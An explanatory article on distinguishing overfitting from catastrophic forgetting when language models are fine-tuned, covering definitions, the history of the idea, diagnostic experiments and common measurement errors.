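# Catastrophic forgetting or overfitting: explaining why performance falls when a neural network is fine-tuned

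## What do overfitting and catastrophic forgetting mean in fine-tuning?

Overfitting and catastrophic forgetting are the two usual explanations for why a neural network gets worse at something when developers train it further on new data. Overfitting means the network has fitted its training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Catastrophic forgetting means the network has lost abilities it had before the new training. Both can happen in a single training run, and a complaint that "performance dropped" could refer to either.

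### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, a computer runs the network on a few examples, measures the error in the outputs, called the loss, and works out which direction to move each weight to reduce it. It then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the weights. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, so a run of ten epochs uses every example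 ten times.

*Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, describes two stages in developing most deep-learning systems. In pretraining, developers train a network on a very large dataset to give it knowledge that will be useful for many later tasks. The resulting network is the base model. In the second stage, they adapt it to a narrower target task. One fast method is to freeze the pretrained weights and train only a simple classifier on top. Fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights and keeps updating them, performs better and has become the common practice.

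Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained their largest model, with 1.27 billion weights, on about 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned it on between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, at least three thousand times less. They chose the fine-tuning sizes to imitate a realistic case, such as an organisation with limited internal documents on one topic.

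They define fine-tuning as further next-token prediction on text from the target domain. This includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. SFT teaches instruction-following to a model that previously only continued text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) add in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that without SFT, a model may have trouble getting a reliable signal from the reinforcement learning that often follows.

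Developers also choose how much of the network to train. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights, trains pairs of small matrices, and adds the product of each pair to the matching original matrix. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536. Freezing the original weights does not by itself protect the old abilities, because the model computes with the sum of the original matrix and the LoRA product.

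### Fitting the sample

The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* defines overfitting as "fitting closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution", meaning the source of both the training examples and new ones. Its chapter *Generalization* illustrates this with two students who prepare for an exam from past papers. Ellie memorises every answer, while Irene, who has a poor memory, learns patterns that give the right answer nine times in ten. If the examiner reuses an old paper, Ellie gets full marks and Irene gets 90 per cent. If the questions are new, Irene may well still get 90 per cent, but Ellie has no memorised answers to use.

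Developers test what a model has learned on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they keep out of training. They can't use the training loss for this because the weights depend on the examples used to compute it. Held-out examples had no part in setting the weights, so the average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole source, subject to sampling error.

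The textbook points out that the best deep-learning models often perform far better on training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only when it prevents lower error on new examples. Usage of "overfitted" varies, however. The same textbook's *Generalization in Deep Learning* calls any model with a large gap overfitted, and by that standard many excellent networks are overfitted.

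Harmful overfitting develops as training continues. Another textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, plots a typical run in which training error keeps falling while test error falls and then rises. The book attributes the rise to overconfidence. As the model fits the training examples, it becomes more confident in an imperfect rule, and its errors on new examples get larger. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned for 12,000 steps and found this U-shaped held-out curve in every configuration they tried, across five model sizes and twelve kinds of text. In the typical run they plot, the training loss approaches zero as the network memorises the dataset. Like most practitioners, they keep the version of the model from the lowest point on the held-out curve.

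### Ones and twos

The idea of catastrophic forgetting comes from psychology. In the late 1980s, researchers who hoped to use neural networks as models of human memory ran into a problem that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen called "catastrophic interference" in 1989. In their best-known experiment, they taught a network to add.

The network was tiny by present standards. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989, *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*). Each digit of the problem had its own twelve input units, and the other four encoded the operation. Three neighbouring units stood for each value, so digits one apart shared two of their three units.

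McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it had mastered them. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two and kept testing it on the ones. Performance on the ones dropped from 100 per cent to 57 after one run through the twos, and to 30 after a second. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that it fell to 20 per cent within the first five trials and 1 per cent after five more, and that by the fifteenth the network got none of the ones right. Performance suffered in the first trials even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets.

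As a control, McCloskey and Cohen mixed the addition problems together and drew them at random, and the same network learned them all. It therefore had room for both the ones and the twos, and the order of training caused it to forget the ones. Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 sums in each set and no overlap between them, and reproduced the collapse. Averaged over five runs, the number of correct ones answers fell from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of training on the twos and to 2.8 after five. Hetherington and Seidenberg disputed how much this mattered, arguing that no child learns arithmetic in such rigid blocks and that the network relearned the ones faster than it learned new sums.

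Some interference between old and new learning was expected. Barnes and Underwood had shown in 1959 that people who learn to pair nonsense syllables with one set of adjectives, and then with another set, gradually forget the first pairs. McCloskey and Cohen distinguished the "mere occurrence" of such interference from the catastrophic kind. In a second experiment, modelled on Barnes and Underwood's, the network again forgot abruptly, whereas people forget gradually.

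Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar result with a different method. He gave networks items to study one after another and then tested whether they could recognise them, as in a standard memory experiment. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also did not get steadily better at telling studied items from unstudied ones as learning went on. None of the variants Ratcliff tried, including one that began with some memory already in place, solved these problems.

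Both papers attribute catastrophic forgetting to the network's use of one shared set of weights for everything it knows. French describes learning as movement through the space of all possible weight settings. Training on the ones brings the network to a point where it answers the ones correctly. Training on the twos then moves it to a point where it answers the twos correctly, and nothing in that training takes account of whether it still gets the ones right. In the addition network, for example, the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 are nearly identical, so a step that pulls the answer to 2 + 3 towards 5 is likely to pull the answer to 1 + 3 towards 5 as well. But French stresses that this same sharing lets a network generalise, because what it learns from one example affects its response to similar examples.

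The word "catastrophic" is now used more loosely. Rofin and colleagues apply it to language models when the loss on data unrelated to the fine-tuning is far above the base model's loss on the same data, but they set no threshold for "far above". In their experiments, four models of about a billion weights each lost part of their general capability during SFT, far short of the complete loss described in 1989. Most recent work uses the term for any loss of old abilities large enough to matter.

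### The definitions in symbols

Let A be the distribution of the old data, B the distribution of the target data, and S the finite sample from B on which the model trains. Training starts from the base model's weights θ₀ and reaches θₜ after t steps. For a model with weights θ, L_A(θ) and L_B(θ) are the average losses over the distributions A and B, and L_S(θ) is the average loss over the examples in S. L_A and L_B can't be computed exactly, so in practice we estimate L_A on held-out text of the kind used in pretraining and L_B on held-out target examples.

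The generalisation gap after t steps is

L_B(θₜ) − L_S(θₜ).

Overfitting does harm when L_B(θₜ) has risen above a minimum it reached earlier in the run while L_S has gone on falling. Forgetting after t steps is

L_A(θₜ) − L_A(θ₀).

The gap compares two losses of one model at one moment, on seen and unseen examples from the same source. Forgetting compares two models, the fine-tuned one and the base model, on a source that the fine-tuning may never touch. A little algebra makes the separation plainer. If the examples in S played no part in pretraining, the gap at θ₀ is zero apart from chance, because the base model has no special acquaintance with them. It follows that

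L_B(θ₀) − L_B(θₜ) = [L_S(θ₀) − L_S(θₜ)] − [L_B(θₜ) − L_S(θₜ)].

In words, the improvement on the target task equals the improvement on the training examples minus the gap that has opened up. The equation doesn't include L_A, so it holds no matter how much of its old ability the model loses.

*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures forgetting as the rise in validation loss above the best value observed for each dataset, which suits a model that trains on several datasets in turn. The two measures differ when new training first helps the old task and then harms it. For example, if the loss on A starts at 2.5, drops to 2.3 and climbs back to 2.5, forgetting is zero relative to the base model but 0.2 relative to the best value. The base model is the natural reference point in fine-tuning, since the user's alternative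 is usually to keep using it unchanged.

The definitions also assume that A and B differ. If a model is fine-tuned on a few pages drawn at random from its own pretraining distribution, A and B are the same, and a held-out loss that rises above the base model's counts as both overfitting and forgetting under these definitions. Real target data lie between this case and a completely different domain, and the closer they are to the pretraining data, the more the two measurements overlap.

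### Fresh data and random weights

Two thought experiments show that neither problem is a form of the other.

Suppose first that target data is unlimited and every training step uses new examples. The model then has no fixed sample to memorise. The loss on each batch, measured before the model trains on it, is as fair an estimate of L_B as the loss on a held-out test set, so no gap can open between the two. But training still changes the weights to lower the loss on B, and nothing in that objective limits how much the model can forget about A.

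In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) measured how much reusing a limited sample adds to test error. They compared a "Real World", where a network trains repeatedly on a limited sample, with an "Ideal World", where an identical network trains for the same number of steps on fresh examples. In one comparison, the real network made 100 passes over 50,000 small images and the ideal one made a single pass over 5 million. The difference between their test errors is the effect of reusing the sample, and it was small. Across 500 randomly chosen network designs, the two test errors were often within 3 per cent of each other, even where the gap between training and test error was large. The networks were image classifiers trained from scratch, and each comparison stopped once the real network had nearly perfect training scores, so the finding doesn't show that endless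 repetition is safe in fine-tuning. But it shows that the gap between training and test error can badly overstate the damage, which is a good reason to reserve "harmful" for a rise in L_B.

Continued pretraining comes close to showing the other half, forgetting without a small sample to overfit. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) took models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and trained them further on new datasets of 200 to 300 billion tokens. Datasets that large leave little scope for memorising by repetition, and Bethune and colleagues remark that when datasets are too big to repeat, training and validation loss tend to be equal. The models learned the new data well. When the learning rate was raised again and then lowered, as in ordinary pretraining, they reached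 a lower loss on the new data than a model trained from the start on both collections. They also forgot a significant amount of the Pile, which a shortage of new data can't explain. German text caused more forgetting than a second English collection, and higher learning rates caused more than lower ones.

A network can also overfit without forgetting. If it starts from random weights, it has no abilities to lose, yet it can overfit as badly as any other network when trained for many epochs on a small sample. The extreme case is a dataset with random labels, where there is no rule to find. Dive into Deep Learning reports that networks can fit such labels perfectly, even in large datasets. Training error falls to zero, but the network can do no better than chance on new examples.

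The second case also exposes a small flaw in the formula for forgetting. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and no knowledge assigns every token the same probability and has a loss of about 10.4. Training on B may make it confidently wrong about A, which raises L_A further. Under the formula, this increase would count as forgetting even though the model never knew anything. The definition should therefore also require that the base model had some ability on A.

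Ordinary fine-tuning uses a small sample and starts from a model that already has useful knowledge, which helps explain why overfitting and forgetting occur together. Repeating training data, a well-known cause of overfitting, can also increase forgetting. *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021) describes further pretraining of T5, a language model from Google, on corpora of different sizes. Eight epochs on a small corpus caused more forgetting than four epochs on a large one, although the small-corpus run took a fifth as many training steps. The corpora also differed in content, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of repetition.

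### Four invented runs

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. An insurer wants a language model to sort customers' letters into ten departments. The base model already gets 42 per cent of them right. It also gets 70 per cent on a test of 1,000 general-knowledge questions that have nothing to do with insurance, and this test serves as the gauge of its old abilities. The insurer tries four fine-tuning runs:

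- Run 1 makes twenty passes over 500 letters at a low learning rate.
- Run 2 makes one pass over 50,000 letters at a high learning rate.
- Run 3 makes twenty passes over 500 letters at a high learning rate.
- Run 4 makes one pass over 500 letters at a learning rate so low that the weights hardly move.

The table gives percentages of correct answers, so that higher is better, whereas with losses lower is better.

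| | Training letters | Held-out letters, best point in run | Held-out letters, end of run | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42 | – | 42 | 70 |
| Run 1: overfitting only | 99 | 74 | 63 | 70 |
| Run 2: forgetting only | 82 | 81 | 81 | 45 |
| Run 3: both | 99 | 73 | 61 | 44 |
| Run 4: failure to learn | 44 | 43 | 43 | 70 |

Run 1 looks like harmful overfitting. The model has nearly memorised its 500 training letters, and its score on unseen letters has fallen from 74 to 63. It still sorts letters far better than the base model did, so an insurer who tested only at the start and the end would see an improvement and miss that the model was better a few epochs earlier.

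In run 2, the model learned the target task well. Its training and held-out scores are within a point of each other, and the held-out score was at its highest when the run ended. But the model lost more than a third of its general knowledge. An insurer that only uses it to sort letters may never notice the loss, and may not mind it. The loss is a serious problem if the insurer also wants the model to answer customers' questions, and training on more letters of the same kind would not fix it.

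Readers need all the columns to tell run 3 apart from runs 1 and 2, because it looks like run 1 on the letters alone and like run 2 on the quiz alone.

Run 4 shows that a poor held-out score is not always a sign of overfitting, because its training score is just as poor. This is underfitting, in which both errors are substantial and the gap between them is small. The remedy is to train more, which is the opposite of the remedy for run 1.

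With 1,000 questions and a score near 70 per cent, chance alone typically shifts the result by about one and a half points, so a fall of a point or so in the last column would mean little. The falls of 25 and 26 points are too large to attribute to chance.

### When forgetting causes overfitting

The table sorts the runs by what the insurer can measure. Sorting them by cause is harder, because losing pretrained knowledge can also lower performance on the target task.

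Pretraining is why a few hundred examples can be enough for fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues point out that networks with hundreds of millions of weights generalise well after fine-tuning on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, which would be hopeless if training started from random weights. The base model already has features, which are internal patterns of activity that respond to useful properties of the input, such as whether a sentence is a question or whether its praise is sarcastic. These features steer fine-tuning towards rules that hold for new examples. If fine-tuning degrades them, the model must fit the training examples in other ways that may not work on new ones. The survey says that catastrophic forgetting leads to overfitting on the target data when labelled data are scarce. It uses the term "representational collapse" for the decay of generalisable features during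 fine-tuning.

Suppose the base model in run 1 could recognise sarcasm, but none of the 500 training letters was sarcastic. Nothing in the training would then preserve that ability. If it faded, the model would start sending held-out letters that say "thank you so much for losing my claim a third time" to the department that handles compliments. The held-out score would fall while the training score stayed near 100, which counts as overfitting under every definition above, even though the cause would be forgetting. The quiz wouldn't reveal the forgetting either, because general-knowledge questions rarely involve sarcasm. Even the pretraining loss might barely change, since it averages over a huge variety of text, little of which is sarcastic.

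How often this happens is uncertain. Rofin and colleagues found that the internal representations of base and fine-tuned models grew further apart as training went on. But features can shift without being lost, and the target task may not use the ones that are lost. Bethune and colleagues found that mixing some pretraining data into the fine-tuning data sometimes lowered the best held-out loss on the target task. This would be expected if fading features had been hurting performance, but the extra data also give the model less opportunity to memorise the target examples, which might explain the benefit by itself. Finding out which cause is at work in a given run would require preserving the old features and checking whether the held-out score still fell.

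## Which measurements and experiments tell the two apart?

Comparing a model's scores from before and after fine-tuning can show that it got worse, but not why. To find the cause, developers need to record several quantities over the whole run. If more than one explanation fits that record, they need further runs that change one thing at a time.

### Four curves

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during fine-tuning. The first should be the base model. For each checkpoint, they measure the training loss, the held-out loss, the pretraining loss and the scores on several abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

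The training loss should be measured on a fixed sample of training examples, because the figure that training software prints is an average over batches, and the weights change from one batch to the next. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) took a fixed sample of 200 training examples and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. In all three of their models, the share was near 98 per cent or higher after 16 passes through the training data and 100 per cent after 32, which is a clear sign of memorisation.

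Recording a task score alongside the held-out loss is useful because one can improve while the other worsens. In the same experiments, the held-out loss kept rising while scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions improved. Some of that discrepancy may arise because the benchmark questions and training examples came from different sources. But loss and accuracy also measure different things, since loss covers every token and penalises confident mistakes heavily, whereas a maths score depends only on the final answer. A rising held-out loss can therefore meet the definition of harmful overfitting even when the answers get no worse.

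The pretraining loss is harder to measure because few developers publish their pretraining data. One substitute for that data is public web text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses the loss on C4, a large scrape of web pages, and *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) uses the rise in loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. Another substitute is text generated by the base model. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted a small Llama chat model from Meta with only the marker that opens a document. The model produced text that resembled a sample of its pretraining data, including the start of a report on a clinical trial, a passage on the origins of Cinderella and some Python code.

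They wanted such text for replay, but it also works as a gauge, with one peculiarity. Write π for the base model and θ for the fine-tuned one. On text x that the base model generates, the average rise in loss is

E[−log p_θ(x)] − E[−log p_π(x)] = E[log p_π(x) − log p_θ(x)],

which is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model. A KL divergence is never negative. The gauge therefore registers every departure from the base model's predictions as damage, even one that corrects a mistake. Public text doesn't have this bias, because fine-tuning can lower the loss on it.

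The four curves together make the simple cases easy to diagnose. If the held-out loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, and the pretraining loss and scores on old tasks hold steady, the run is overfitting. If the held-out loss is still falling while the pretraining loss rises and scores on old tasks fall, the model is forgetting. A training loss that has hardly moved points to underfitting. If the pretraining loss is steady but the score for just one old ability collapses, either the damage is too narrow to show up in an average over all kinds of text, or the model has changed how it answers and its correct answers are no longer scored as correct. If all four curves look healthy but users still complain, they are probably asking for something that differs from the target data.

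When a model gets worse on both held-out fine-tuning data and its earlier abilities, the timing helps tell forgetting from overfitting. If an ability declines before the held-out loss starts to rise, harmful overfitting can't be the cause, because it hasn't begun. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which the held-out loss falls by the second epoch and then rises. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, scored 0.78 before fine-tuning on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. It scored 0.73 after two epochs on a support task and 0.34 after eight. So some forgetting came before the overfitting, but most of it came during the same epochs. These results don't show whether repeating the examples caused the later decline or whether any further training would have.

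### Changing one thing at a time

The table sets out four experiments that can separate the explanations. The middle columns give the result to expect if each one is right.

| Change | If overfitting caused the drop | If forgetting caused the drop | What the result cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh target examples in place of repeats, same number of steps | Held-out performance recovers | Old abilities fall about as far as before | Whether less repetition helped, or more variety |
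| Same architecture, trained from random weights | Held-out loss still falls and then rises | The drop disappears, since there was nothing to lose | How the pretrained model fits the same data |
| Replay added, same number of passes over the target data | Held-out loss still turns upward | Old abilities hold, and so does any target performance that depended on them | Whether replay protected old knowledge or merely made memorising harder |
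| Runs compared at the same training loss or target score | Held-out losses differ at equal training loss | Pretraining losses differ at equal target performance | Why the runs differ |

The comparison with fresh examples applies the "Real World" and "Ideal World" design of Nakkiran and colleagues to fine-tuning. The learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of steps must all stay the same, or the result will mix the effect of repetition with that of longer training. A developer with no spare data can still run it by comparing training on all the examples with training on half of them for twice as many passes. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports such a comparison. With the total number of example passes held equal, 10,000 fresh examples gave a lower held-out loss on the target task than repeated training on 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16 per cent on average.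 Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9 per cent on average.

Kopiczko and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison and got the opposite result on benchmark scores. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, an open model, on long worked solutions for 51,200 steps, one example per step. The model trained on 400 examples for 128 passes scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, than the one trained on 51,200 examples once. This was despite a learning rate chosen to suit the single pass. They found no more catastrophic forgetting with repetition than without it. We would expect this if forgetting depends on how far training moves the weights rather than on how often an example recurs. The finding also weakens the case, from the T5 comparison of small and large corpora, that repetition itself causes forgetting.

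A cruder experiment is to train a network from random weights on the same data. If its held-out loss starts to rise, the dataset is small enough to cause overfitting without any forgetting, since this network has no pretraining to forget. But a large language model trained from random weights on 500 examples will learn almost nothing general, so its failure is little evidence about a pretrained model fine-tuned on the same 500. The experiment is most useful when the target dataset is large enough to train a decent network from scratch. That network's held-out score then also serves as a baseline. If a fine-tuned model's score falls to the baseline, the model has lost the benefit of its pretraining on this task, regardless of its loss on the pretraining data.

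Replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one, is a more direct test of forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained a small network of 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed when training on the next one began. When they added replay, using examples generated by a frozen copy of the network, accuracy no longer collapsed.

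A failed replay experiment is harder to interpret, because the replay data can themselves do damage. The same researchers fine-tuned the small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are unpublished, so they used text from another model's pretraining mix instead. Training on that text in the ordinary way caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model now had a second unfamiliar dataset to learn. When they used the same text only to penalise changes in the model's predictions, the forgetting almost vanished. So if replay doesn't help, a developer should check whether the replay itself is at fault before ruling out forgetting.

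If replay improves the held-out target score, it may have protected useful features or only slowed memorisation. The results of Bethune and colleagues leave the same question open. A control run can separate the two explanations by replacing the replay data with the same amount of text unrelated to the old ability. If the target score improves just as much, the improvement did not come from protecting useful features.

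The last row of the table deals with unequal training. Forgetting tends to grow as training continues, so a method that learns faster can look worse only because it has learned more by the time it is tested. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* therefore compares training algorithms at the same fine-tuning loss. Comparing them at the same score on the target task also works. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found two settings for the same model whose scores differed by 1.03 points on a tool-use task, which is one question on the 97-question test, but by 9.27 points on old abilities. Such a gap shows that much of the forgetting was not necessary for learning the task, but it doesn't show which part of the settings caused it.

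### What a single benchmark misses

All of these experiments require a measure of old abilities, and developers often use one familiar test, such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) show in *CapTrack* that familiar tests can miss a large loss of ability. They fine-tuned an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on legal data. Its scores rose by 0.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7 per cent on IFEval, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4 per cent.

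CapTrack combines 28 existing benchmarks, adapted and cut down to about 19,300 test items, and groups them under three headings. "CAN" covers what a model can do when prompted favourably: knowledge, reasoning, reading, sticking to sources, and maintaining these abilities when the wording, domain or language changes. "WILL" covers what it does by default, such as whether it attempts an underspecified request and how long its answers are. "HOW" covers execution: following instructions, producing a required format, using tools, keeping track of a conversation and citing sources. Results are percentage changes relative to the model before the new training, so a fall of 16.4 per cent would take a score of 50 down to 41.8. Falls of more than 20 per cent count as catastrophic.

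The study covers seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, in versions trained on legal and on medical data. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers caused the largest losses. On the legal data, knowledge and skills fell by 4.3 per cent in the Llama models and 11.3 per cent in the Gemma models, mostly in maths and code. Multilingual performance fell most in Llama, by up to 29.4 per cent. The largest drop was 54.9 per cent, on underspecified tasks, because the Gemma models had started refusing them. Under matched training conditions, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, caused an average loss of under 3 per cent, against 12.66 per cent for fine-tuning on example answers. Larger models did not consistently lose less, and replacing the legal data with general-purpose instruction data did not reliably help.

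Each of these models saw its training data only once per stage, so repeated passes over a small sample can't explain the performance losses. This makes the study a good example of forgetting without the usual conditions for overfitting.

However, Thede and colleagues count any systematic drift that harms capabilities, behaviour or reliability as forgetting. Llama's answers became 35.8 per cent less wordy, and they count this as forgetting along with lost arithmetic. But a model that learns from short legal answers to write short answers may still be able to write long ones. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. The results under "CAN" are the most relevant for telling forgetting from overfitting. Those under the other two headings are best read as warnings that the model now behaves differently, which can also distort its scores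 under "CAN".

Few developers will run 28 benchmarks on every checkpoint. Joshi and colleagues tested nine abilities: code, instruction-following, truthfulness, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful requests. They found that a small subset of these was enough for choosing between settings. Testing all nine, plus a second language because of the CapTrack results, would catch most of the losses described above.

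### A test that could not fail

Researchers can draw the wrong inference even from the right benchmarks. In *Synthesis by Design*, for example, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 39,000 maths problems with step-by-step solutions, starting from the training sets of GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH (secondary-school competition problems). They fine-tuned several models on the new problems for two epochs. Qwen-2-7B improved from 67.55 to 78.01 per cent on the GSM8K test but fell from 46.2 to 39.7 per cent on the MATH test.

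Xu and colleagues attributed the fall to catastrophic forgetting. To check, they counted the problems that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning but incorrectly afterwards, and found about 9.1 per cent on MATH. The net fall was smaller, at 6.5 points, and they took this as support for their explanation.

The comparison can't support it. Let l be the share of all problems that went from right to wrong, and g the share that went from wrong to right. Then

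score before − score after = l − g.

Since g can't be negative, l is always at least as large as the net fall, whether the cause is forgetting, overfitting, a faulty answer-checker or chance. So no result of the count could have been evidence against forgetting.

The "9.1 per cent" must be a share of all problems rather than of those the model first got right, because 9.1 per cent of 46.2 is only 4.2 points, too little to produce a fall of 6.5. On the 5,000 problems of the MATH test, the figures are roughly as follows.

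| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 1,855 | 455 | 2,310 |
| Wrong before | 130 | 2,560 | 2,690 |
| Total | 1,985 | 3,015 | 5,000 |

After fine-tuning, the model failed about a fifth of the problems it could previously solve and solved 130 that it previously could not. If the 585 changed answers had been equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be about 24 problems, or half a percentage point. The actual net loss was 325 problems, which is too large to attribute to luck, but we can't tell from these counts alone why the score fell.

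Right-to-wrong changes are common even when nobody suspects forgetting. On GSM8K, 2.5 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong while the score rose by more than ten points. *MUSCLE* (2024) documents such changes across many model updates, including ones that improve the overall score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K about a dance teacher who has five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly counted 33 classes a week. The newer Qwen3 interpreted the question as one class each weekday, counted 13, and got her earnings wrong. Forgetting did not cause this error, because Qwen3 is a new model rather than a fine-tuned Qwen2.5.

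Counting losses and gains separately is still good practice, because an average can hide large changes that cancel out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, arguing that learning one fact does not make up for losing another. On multiple-choice tests, they also subtract the changes they would expect from guessing. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on four-option questions both before and after training. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, its 30 per cent of wrong answers imply another 10 per cent that it got right by luck. Harmon and colleagues multiply that 10 per cent by the overall error rate of 30 per cent, and so expect 3 per cent of questions to go from right to wrong by chance. This is probably too low. If the model guesses again on the same questions after training, it will miss three in four of those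 it first got right by luck, so 7.5 per cent of all questions will go from right to wrong with no change in knowledge.

A safer baseline is to run the base model twice and count how often its answers differ. This is still necessary at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most probable token. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), results varied about as much between repeated runs at temperature zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more.

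A fall in Qwen-2-7B's score on the MATH test could be overfitting, forgetting, or neither. About 17,600 of the 39,000 training problems came from MATH's own training set, so the test was close to held-out data for the target task. Xu and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned model gave shorter answers and used less background knowledge, which suggests that it had learned a new style of answering.

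Two more training runs could have helped tell overfitting from forgetting. One would have repeated the original run with fresh problems in place of the second epoch. The other would have repeated it with mathematical text from outside the two collections mixed in as replay. Recovery with fresh problems would have pointed to overfitting, and recovery with replay would have pointed to forgetting. If neither had helped, the shorter answers would have become the leading explanation.

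Their conclusion may still be right. Two epochs is not much repetition. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, models could be trained for up to 64 passes over the target data before overfitting, though in a different setting. Five other maths datasets of the same size also lowered Qwen's MATH score, to between 23.9 and 40.8 per cent. Mistral and Llama models, which began below 5 per cent on the same test, improved with every dataset. This pattern fits forgetting, since only Qwen had much to lose, but it fits a harmful change in answering style equally well.

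### False drops and hidden ones

Some drops come from differences in measurement, so the most basic precaution is to measure the base model and the fine-tuned model in exactly the same way. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, the most common self-deception is to compare a careful measurement of one's own model with a leaderboard figure that someone else obtained under different conditions.

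Scores often fall because fine-tuning has changed the format of a model's answers. Benchmark software usually looks for the answer in a particular place, such as a letter after the word "Answer" or a number in a box. Harmon and colleagues inspected models fine-tuned on programming problems that appeared to have forgotten a great deal. When the options were numbers, some of the models gave the number instead of the letter beside it. Others put the answer inside Python code. The software marked these answers wrong, though a human reader might have accepted them. A more lenient parser can make the opposite error. If it accepts the last number in the text, it will sometimes give credit for a number that wasn't given as the answer. Reading fifty of the answers newly marked wrong is a quick way to check whether format is the cause.

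Limits on output length can produce an even larger false drop. A model that reasons at length scores zero on a question if it reaches the limit before answering. In the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, models that had seen a large dataset once finished only 24 per cent of their answers within 30,000 tokens, while those trained for 32 epochs finished about 89 per cent. So part of the advantage of repetition was that the models had learned to end their answers. Developers should report the share of unfinished answers beside every score. If that share changes with fine-tuning, they should compare the models again with a higher limit.

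A fall in score may also be noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports running nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores on small mathematics tests varied by 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024, one of these tests, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7 per cent on it over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two single runs of that model, with no fine-tuning in between, would typically differ by almost 7 points, which could be mistaken for serious forgetting. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. They also recommend keeping the hardware and software the same, because they saw a model's score vary by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

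Leaked test questions are more troublesome, because they can either create a drop or conceal one. If the questions were in the base model's pretraining data, part of its score may reflect memorised answers, which further training can erase. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers planted benchmark questions in the training data of an open model. Continuing the pretraining for 13 per cent of the remaining time removed 87 per cent of the accuracy gained from the planted questions. An observer who didn't know about the leak would have seen the score fall and concluded that the model had lost an ability, when it had mostly lost memorised answers.

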